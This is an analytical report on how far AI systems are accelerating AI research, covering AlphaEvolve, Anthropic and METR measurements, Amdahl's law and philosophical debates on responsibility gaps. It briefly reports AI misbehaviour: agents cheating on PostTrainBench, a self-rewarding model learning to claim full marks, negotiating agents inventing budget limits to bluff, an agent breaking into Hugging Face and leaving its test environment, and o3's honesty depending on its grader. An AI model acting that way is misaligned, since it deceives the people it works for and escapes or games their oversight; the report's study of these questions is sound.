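Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early success. People give the system a working program, mark the parts it may change and write an evaluation program that returns a score. Gemini models then propose edits. The system runs each new version, stores the promising ones and shows some of them to the models to build on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which sped up a kernel used in Gemini's training by 23% on average and cut total training time by 1%. It also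 sped up a version of FlashAttention, another kernel, by up to 32.5%. According to Google DeepMind, such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time.

OpenAI has since used its models in a similar way. The newsletter Turing Post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised kernels in OpenAI's production systems and improved the small model it uses for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and a large one checks them together. OpenAI is also changing its programming tools as models do more of the programming. Triton, its language for writing kernels, makes many detailed choices automatically, which had begun to hinder the models. A newer tool, Gluon, leaves more of those choices to the programmer.

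Anthropic repeats the same test for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

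Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Better code could in principle make a program that uses only 1% of a chip's capacity up to 100 times as fast, but it could at most double the speed of one that already uses half the capacity of the same chip. Companies that spend heavily on training have already removed much of the obvious waste.

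Speeding up one part of a run also has a limited effect on the whole. In AlphaEvolve's results for Gemini, a 23% faster kernel cut training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5%. Anthropic's test is best read as a comparison of models with each other and with a skilled person on the same task. By that standard, progress in a year was very large.

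Speeding up code meets the four conditions more easily than the other jobs a model can do for its successor. The task is clear, and a faster kernel is the kind of result everyone expects. The main risk is that the checks miss something, such as errors on untested inputs or small rounding errors that add up over a long run. Faster code also doesn't change the successor's behaviour if it computes the same thing, although the savings may allow more experiments.

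### Who sets the options and the score

*TrainExplorer* writes the search for a training method as

*s** = arg max *E*(θ_*s*), for *s* in *S*

The search trains a model with each method *s* in a set *S* and keeps the method whose weights θ_*s* get the highest score from the evaluator *E*. Zoph and Le's team fixed both *S* and *E*. With AlphaEvolve, people still write *E*, but *S* includes any edit that Gemini can propose to the marked code. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes an agent as having "complete freedom in its approach", apart from a few constraints, but the agent does not decide how the benchmark scores the result.

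A larger *S* makes it harder to predict how an agent will reach a high score, and the cheating on PostTrainBench is one consequence. People can cope with this unpredictability if they trust *E* and can inspect the winning method. Losing control of *E* is more serious, because they have no independent way to tell whether the search succeeded.

Even a careful search for a better *E* may not help much. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) follows an earlier experiment by the same team, in which small artificial agents were rewarded for satisfying simulated needs but could also reset those needs with an easy action. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task. In the follow-up, a program searched twelve settings of a similar reward for the version that best served the designer's goal. The version it chose gave no protection against the shortcut, which had been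 absent during the search.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, went further and had a small Qwen model reward each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Training then reinforced the answers it rated highly. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. One version professed love for the universe, another wrote like a Party loyalist, another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to state that its answer was complete and deserved full marks.

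Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. People still chose the prompts, the training method and the number of steps. But nobody could have listed those personalities in advance, and there was no stated aim to check them against.

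## AI systems running AI research, and how much they speed it up

When an agent tunes a training run, people have already decided what counts as a better model. Research also involves deciding which questions to ask, which experiments might answer them and when to give up on an idea. An AI system that made all of those decisions would not meet the fourth condition for a tool, which is that people choose the ends. Anthropic has tested how well its models make some of these decisions.

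### A research project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for those people.

The scoring used a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method of supervision is good if it gets the strong model close to the ceiling without those answers:

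share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and roughly $18,000 of computing. With a floor of 60 points and a ceiling of 80, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments they designed themselves, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and decided what to try next. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic describes setting this direction as the only meaningful human role.

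The agents worked for 800 hours, ten times as long as the two researchers if each worked a 40-hour week. But agents can work simultaneously, and these cost about $22.50 an hour, so a company may not care much about the difference. A bigger weakness is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that the agents, with so much time to raise one score, found methods that suited the test better than the underlying problem.

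People therefore still chose the goal, but they left more of how to reach it to the agents than an engineer does when asking for a faster kernel. The problem also suited agents because progress on it had a numerical score, which many research questions lack.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's other study looked at smaller decisions, made while its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 when the researcher took a detour that held up the work. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

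Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, which made their moves easier to improve on, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

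The two results can be combined. If a share *f* of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the model would win

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

of the comparisons. This reaches 50% only when *f* is about 0.68. So Claude would be the better guide overall only if researchers took a wrong turn at more than two thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely.

The improvement between models is more informative because both were tested on the same selected moments. With 129 moments, though, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The judge also had the actual result of the researcher's step but had to estimate the result of the model's. It might have favoured suggestions from another Claude model, although its verdicts on the strong moves suggest that any such bias was limited.

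Choosing a good next step within an investigation is also different from choosing what to investigate. Anthropic argues that this difference may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, Claude could greatly speed up research without ever being good at choosing problems. That is plausible, but the argument is only about speed, and people would still be choosing what to research.

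### What outsiders have measured

Independent tests show rapid progress on research tasks with checkable answers. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It had earlier doubled about every seven months, but by then it was doubling roughly every four.

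As models improve, METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills used in AI research and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

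Agents have done worse when success is harder to define. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote in Kapoor and colleagues' open-ended projects, and agents on PostTrainBench sometimes cheated instead of training a better model. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. It cited its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had done so.

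Tests of a model also can't show how much faster a company's research is going. An agent might do twelve hours of work in one hour and then wait a week for chips. CSET judged existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for understanding or forecasting automated AI research, and said outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR tried to get better information from inside Anthropic when it investigated the company in the autumn of 2026.

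### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try them, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

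METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split.

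METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

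The explanation is reasonable, since a description of which research methods work best would be valuable to a competitor. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR has some reason to be tactful. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its team was not unanimous.

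### The benchmark behind the estimate

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the effect of METR's choices, such as how it assumed task difficulty is distributed. Reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

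Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting increase in the rate of progress more plausible, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. METR dated each unreleased model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

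When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would mean the acceleration is smaller than it looks. It also suggests that other companies may instead tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 too low. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

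These doubts mostly concern the size of the change, since even the lowest alternative result is above 1. The index also covers only tasks that people can specify and grade, and METR is unsure how closely the scores track wider abilities.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster by hiring people, buying chips or finding a better method, so faster improvement isn't by itself evidence that AI is speeding up AI R&D. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

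METR presents the 80% as a subjective and very uncertain guess. It is the share of the increase in speed that is due to AI, not the share of research done by AI. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so on this reading AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

Anthropic's staff didn't agree on an explanation either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that AI help had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

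In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by suggesting that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's public index also roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic had no such speedup in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If AI assistance were driving the whole field, one might expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice, but each company's progress sped up only once.

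This fits the public data well and agrees with METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025. The disagreement is about what sustained the faster rate in 2026. A new training method could explain it, since OpenAI's rate also stayed high after 2024. METR saw evidence that pointed to AI, but Anthropic redacted much of it. Outsiders therefore have much stronger grounds for believing that Anthropic sped up than for believing any particular figure for AI's share of the speedup.

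### What Anthropic had told the public in August

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

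The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy also used a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had made a related criticism of the February report, saying that it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

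Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", might still have been true in October if AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 then. The company was estimating the effect of AI alone, whereas METR's doubling includes every cause. But a reader of the public report couldn't have known how close to 2 the private estimate was.

The August report also contained evidence that Claude could not yet replace the research staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* describes CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that Claude Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Anthropic reported a score of 62.8%, and thought a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85%.

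However, Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Model 2, which Anthropic had no plan to release, was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and staff were using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

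### From faster progress to faster researchers

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The result also describes a different quantity from METR's estimate, and several published figures are easy to confuse in the same way.

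| Source of the estimate | What became faster | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Their own work | about 12 |
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Their own output | about 4 |
| Kwa, from code merged by mid-2026 | A researcher's output | about 2.5 |
| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | about 2 |

Staff can overestimate how much AI speeds up research because they also use it for work they would otherwise not have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were valuable, but Anthropic counts them as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't shorten any research project by four years. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually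 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends asking employees who have thought carefully about the question and adjusting for such extra work, even if the sample is less representative.

Making researchers much faster may speed up AI progress only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, put the speedup from AI at 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for overall AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) instead supposes that progress has doubled and asks how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

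In the first of three steps in the argument, Cotra separates the two sources of better models, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If progress doubles, the total becomes four. Compute still contributes one, because its growth hasn't sped up, so algorithms must contribute three and improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

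The next step is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour *L* and computing for experiments *K* matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is

*A* = *L*^½ × *K*^½

If *K* grows as before, tripling *A* requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times. The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, though the figure could be much higher or lower.

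Ten is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but both are too uncertain for their agreement to be strong evidence. The same model gives a different result if it starts from Kwa's estimate that researchers got about 2.5 times as much done. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, so algorithms would contribute 1.6 units a year instead of one. With one unit from compute, total progress would be 2.6 units instead of two, or 1.3 times the old rate, which is the low end of METR's range.

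Some of the difference may be real change, because Kwa used code figures from the second quarter of 2026 and staff had stronger models by October. Some could come from the formula, since nobody knows whether labour and computing matter equally. AI may also have contributed less to the doubling than METR thinks. The published evidence can't separate these explanations.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing explains why a tenfold gain in part of the work can produce a much smaller gain overall. Amdahl's law applies when one part of a job speeds up and the rest does not. If that part used to take a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

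*S* = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part a hundred times faster, the project would take 20.8 hours, or about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would limit the speedup to a factor of 5.

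Those 20 hours were a fifth of the project before AI, but they are 71% of the 28-hour version. Halving them would cut the project to 18 hours, and making AI faster would help much less. The 20 hours may include time a researcher spends waiting for a training run, as well as human work.

Anthropic has already hit this limit in code review, and employees working with Claude now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but the details are redacted.

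Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that if researchers spent half their time coding, and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so they must have changed what they do with code, for example by testing ideas they would once have skipped. The law is therefore a better guide to how fast a company finishes a given project than to everything the company might do with faster tools.

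### What speed reveals about who is directing the work

Several different arrangements could double the speed of research:

- AI does about 56% of the original work ten times faster, and people do the rest as before.
- AI does half of the work almost instantly, and people do the other half.
- AI does everything, including choosing the questions, at twice the pace of people.

AI chooses the ends only in the last of these, yet METR's estimate would be the same for all three.

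The overall speedup limits how much of the work can continue at the old pace. If research became ten times faster, work still done at the old pace could have taken up at most a tenth of the original time. If it became twice as fast, the limit would be half. But choosing a direction may take very little time. A research director could spend a morning deciding what a thousand agents will investigate for the next month. People could therefore do a tiny share of the work and still choose its goals. They could also spend all day approving proposals they barely understand, and have little influence over those goals.

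Other evidence suggests that people still direct the research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Companies could measure who is in charge more directly by recording who proposed each major experiment, how often people turned down an agent's proposal, and whether those people could explain why.

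Speed has a clearer effect on the third condition, that people can check the result or the tool. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have improved in that time as much as they used to in about 22 weeks. Brinsa argues that if models help to build their successors, oversight either happens or doesn't in the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure. Model 2, for example, was already writing code and generating data inside Anthropic while outsiders had no way to test it.

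## Who is responsible when an AI system helped make the fault

An unreleased model inside a company can produce code and data that end up in a product the public uses. If the product hurts someone, the fault may lie in code or data that no person wrote or read. Philosophers were asking who deserves the blame in such cases long before AI systems did much of this work.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the consequences. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

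No manual can describe everything that a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer's learning program worked correctly, but the lift had since changed its own settings. Matthias's argument has two premises:

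1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines can't control or predict some of what those machines do.

So none of these people are responsible for that behaviour. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly. He also thinks programmers have lost control in stages. They could read and correct the rules in older AI systems, but they can only test a neural network from the outside. With genetic programming, in which simulated evolution writes the software, they have made "a machine that programs itself". An AI agent that writes training code for the next model fits that description at least as well.

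Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Blaming them for its choices would also be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
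- The officer who launched the aircraft took a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But an aircraft that really chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun, and at some point blaming the officer becomes unfair.
- The aircraft can't be to blame, because blame implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.

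Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. But the comparison seems to count against him. Most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle, because he gave life-and-death decisions to people who couldn't answer for them.

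### Control over the decision to delegate

Matthias's second premise concerns the moment when the machine acts, but people usually had more control earlier. The lift's maker couldn't predict each trip, but it could predict that a lift designed to minimise the average wait would sometimes leave someone waiting a long time. It could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

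He also says that statistics about how often a machine works well can't settle who is responsible for its errors, since they don't guarantee that it will work. But people are often held responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A company that sells brakes knowing that one in a thousand will fail can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which one.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks. She can't control the vehicle or predict exactly what it will do, but she is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders. So a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs thinks people who believe in such gaps have yet to say which behaviour would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause damage, but becomes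 blameless because the machine is autonomous.

Königs leaves open whether responsibility gaps exist, but Johannes Himmelreich and Daniel Tigard deny that they arise. Tigard's 2021 paper is titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Sven Nyholm argues that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, which leaves much less room for a gap.

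What people can foresee also changes as evidence accumulates. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay apply the criminal-law idea of recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They tested AI agents in fifty trials with repeated setbacks, and the agents never drifted from the assigned goal. In a separate negotiation experiment, agents invented budget limits to get a better deal, though nobody had told them to bluff. A developer who knows of such results can't easily call a similar act by its own agent unforeseeable. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, every developer had reason to expect that an agent might leave its test environment.

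### Blame, compensation and explanation

The first premise, that responsibility needs control and knowledge, seems to conflict with how people answer for animals and organisations, as when a dog's owner pays for a bite. Königs separates blame from what he calls moral liability, a duty to compensate someone for damage. The owner of a well-trained, securely fenced dog that had never bitten anyone might owe the victim money without deserving blame. So the example shows that people can owe compensation for something they didn't control, but it doesn't show that they can deserve blame for it.

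Developers also have a weaker case than dog owners for denying responsibility. As Gervais and Nay point out, nobody engineered the dog, whereas people designed the AI system and chose its objectives. Developers also chose how to train it and whether to release it.

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap helps explain why such cases feel different from ordinary accidents. He says a gap exists when something that is only minimally an agent does something that nobody is responsible for, but that a person would have been responsible for doing. If a company's employee had carried out the Medicare break-in, the employee would be to blame, and perhaps the company too. When an AI agent does it, the company may be just as much to blame, but nobody bears the employee's share. Königs objects that the definition leaves open details that determine whether the imagined person would be responsible.

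Blame is also only part of what people want after a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into several:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others what happened and why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain to citizens a decision made with AI |
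| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out |

The objections to Matthias mostly concern culpability. The other responsibility gaps may be more serious when AI helps to build AI, because a company can accept the blame for a model's behaviour and still be unable to explain it. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, similarly concludes that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility but not in culpability.

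Königs thinks that any responsibility gaps that exist are not much to worry about. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree partly about words. A case where everyone took proper care and nobody deserves blame may be no worse than other accidents, as long as the victim gets compensation and an explanation.

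### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

If no person deserves all the blame, perhaps the AI system deserves some. The philosopher Christian List defends this possibility in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by comparing AI systems with companies. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster. Treating the company itself as responsible would have avoided this gap. List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that a company's responsibility doesn't simply reduce to its members' responsibility.

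List accepts that the wish to fill a gap isn't a good enough reason to blame something. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even if nobody else is. To be responsible, he says, something must meet three conditions:

- it can judge what is right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements;
- it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its options;
- it has enough control to choose between them.

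Some companies can be held responsible because they have procedures for judging their own conduct, such as ethics committees. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't be held responsible too. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, could answer for its actions and had insurance or other funds to pay for any harm.

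Today's models can discuss right and wrong fluently, but that doesn't show that they meet the first condition. In the experiment with o3, whether the model kept a promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader. A person who was honest only when it benefited them could still be responsible, because we assume they understand why lying is wrong. It is much less clear that o3 understands this. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI's quality.

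Even if a model did qualify, blaming it would probably achieve little. It has no money of its own, so its developer would pay any fine. Deleting it would have little effect if the developer kept a copy, and retraining it would be a repair rather than a punishment. Bryson, who thinks machines shouldn't be moral agents, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a related case against legal personhood for AI in 2017. They concluded that personhood might protect some uncertain moral interests, but that these matter less than the difficulty of holding such "persons" to account when they violate other people's rights. Gervais and Nay add that personhood could shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control.

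List shares that last worry. He doesn't want companies to escape responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it", a defence that California law already bars in civil cases. Where AI systems can't be responsible, he suggests making their owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. He thinks an AI system's responsibility would add to, not replace, that of the people who designed, authorised or operated it. For now, a developer meets his three conditions much better than its models do, and it can also pay for the harm.

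### A flaw that passes through three models

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that gives advice on household jobs. An engineer asks model A, a coding agent, to write a filter that removes boilerplate, such as cookie notices and copyright lines, from web pages. A's filter deletes every sentence that appears on more than 1,000 pages. This removes the boilerplate, but also many safety warnings, such as the one against mixing bleach with ammonia, because websites copy them word for word.

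Model B trains on what is left. It learns a lot about cleaning, but the data contains few good explanations that include a warning. The company then uses B to grade model C's answers during reinforcement learning. B gives slightly higher scores to answers without warnings, so C learns to leave them out. A customer asks C how to clean a badly stained bathroom, and C recommends two products, one containing bleach and the other ammonia. The customer uses them together and ends up in hospital.

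| Link | Who decided | Who could have known | Who could have checked | How the company profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes the filter | The engineer who accepted it | Anyone who knew that websites copy safety warnings | The engineer, by reading a sample of deleted sentences | It saved an engineer's time |
| B learns from the filtered text and grades C | The team that chose B as the grader | The same team, since a grader's preferences shape the model it trains | The team, by giving B pairs of answers that differ only in a warning | It saved the cost of human graders |
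| C advises the customer | The managers who released C | Anyone who expected questions about cleaning products | Testers, by asking such questions and having people read the answers | It sold the assistant |

Nobody told any of the models to leave out warnings, and it would have been hard to predict that a rule about repeated sentences would put someone in hospital. But anyone selling household advice could predict that some of it might be dangerous, especially advice about chemicals.

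The first check would also have taken little work. If 1% of the deleted sentences were safety warnings, a random sample of 200 would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one. Reading the filtered pages would have been less useful, because missing sentences are hard to notice, just as some inherited traits leave no visible sign in synthetic data. By the time C was on sale, finding the cause would have meant working backwards through two other models.

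Now suppose everyone was careful. The engineer read 200 deleted sentences and happened to see no warnings, the team tested B, and C answered hundreds of test questions about cleaning safely. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. The company still chose to sell the assistant and made money from it, so the company rather than the customer should bear the cost when the assistant injures someone.

### What changes as the chain gets longer

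Suppose C writes the filter for another model, and so on for several more generations. If investigators have an 80% chance of working out what happened at each link, independently of the others, they can reconstruct a chain of three links about 51% of the time and a chain of ten about 11% of the time. The real chance could be lower, because engineers leave and companies delete old models and data. List mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like those on aircraft, which would help investigators if it covered training as well as use.

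*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) distinguishes cases in which we don't know who is responsible from cases in which control is in the wrong place. A longer development chain mainly makes it harder to know who is responsible. This matters less if one company ran every stage, because the customer can blame that company without knowing which stage failed.

The company may also have known more than any one of its staff. Perhaps one engineer knew that the filter deleted repeated sentences and a safety specialist knew that websites copy warnings, but they never spoke, so neither knew enough to see the danger. The company had both pieces of information but no procedure for combining them, which is the sort of failure List describes at the ferry company.

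A longer chain of models weakens the case against individuals. The engineer who accepted A's filter could hardly have foreseen its effect on a model nine generations later. But whoever approves each release makes a new decision and has a new chance to test the model. If agents ran the whole chain and people stopped approving releases, the last human decisions would be to start the process and to leave it running. People could be responsible for those decisions, though they might be unable to explain much about the harm that followed.

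### Three models from three companies

In another version of the example, a different company makes each model. The first sells A as a general coding agent. The second uses A to write the filter, trains B and sells B as a grader. The third uses B to train C and sells C to the public. Companies already depend on each other in this way. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron partly on data that Alibaba's models generated.

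The third company is probably the most responsible. It chose the product, knew what customers would ask and could have tested C without knowing anything about A or B. The second company is also responsible if it sold B for grading safety advice without checking how B treated warnings. The first company is the least responsible, since it supplied a general agent and had no say in what the filter was for. This would change if it knew, but did not disclose, that A often wrote filters that deleted too much.

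The third company can't read the sentences that the second company's filter deleted, and may not know that there was a filter. Matthias's point about manuals applies here. If the second company discloses how it prepared B's data, the third can look for the resulting problems. If the second company keeps this secret, it retains most of the control over that risk and should bear more of the responsibility for it.

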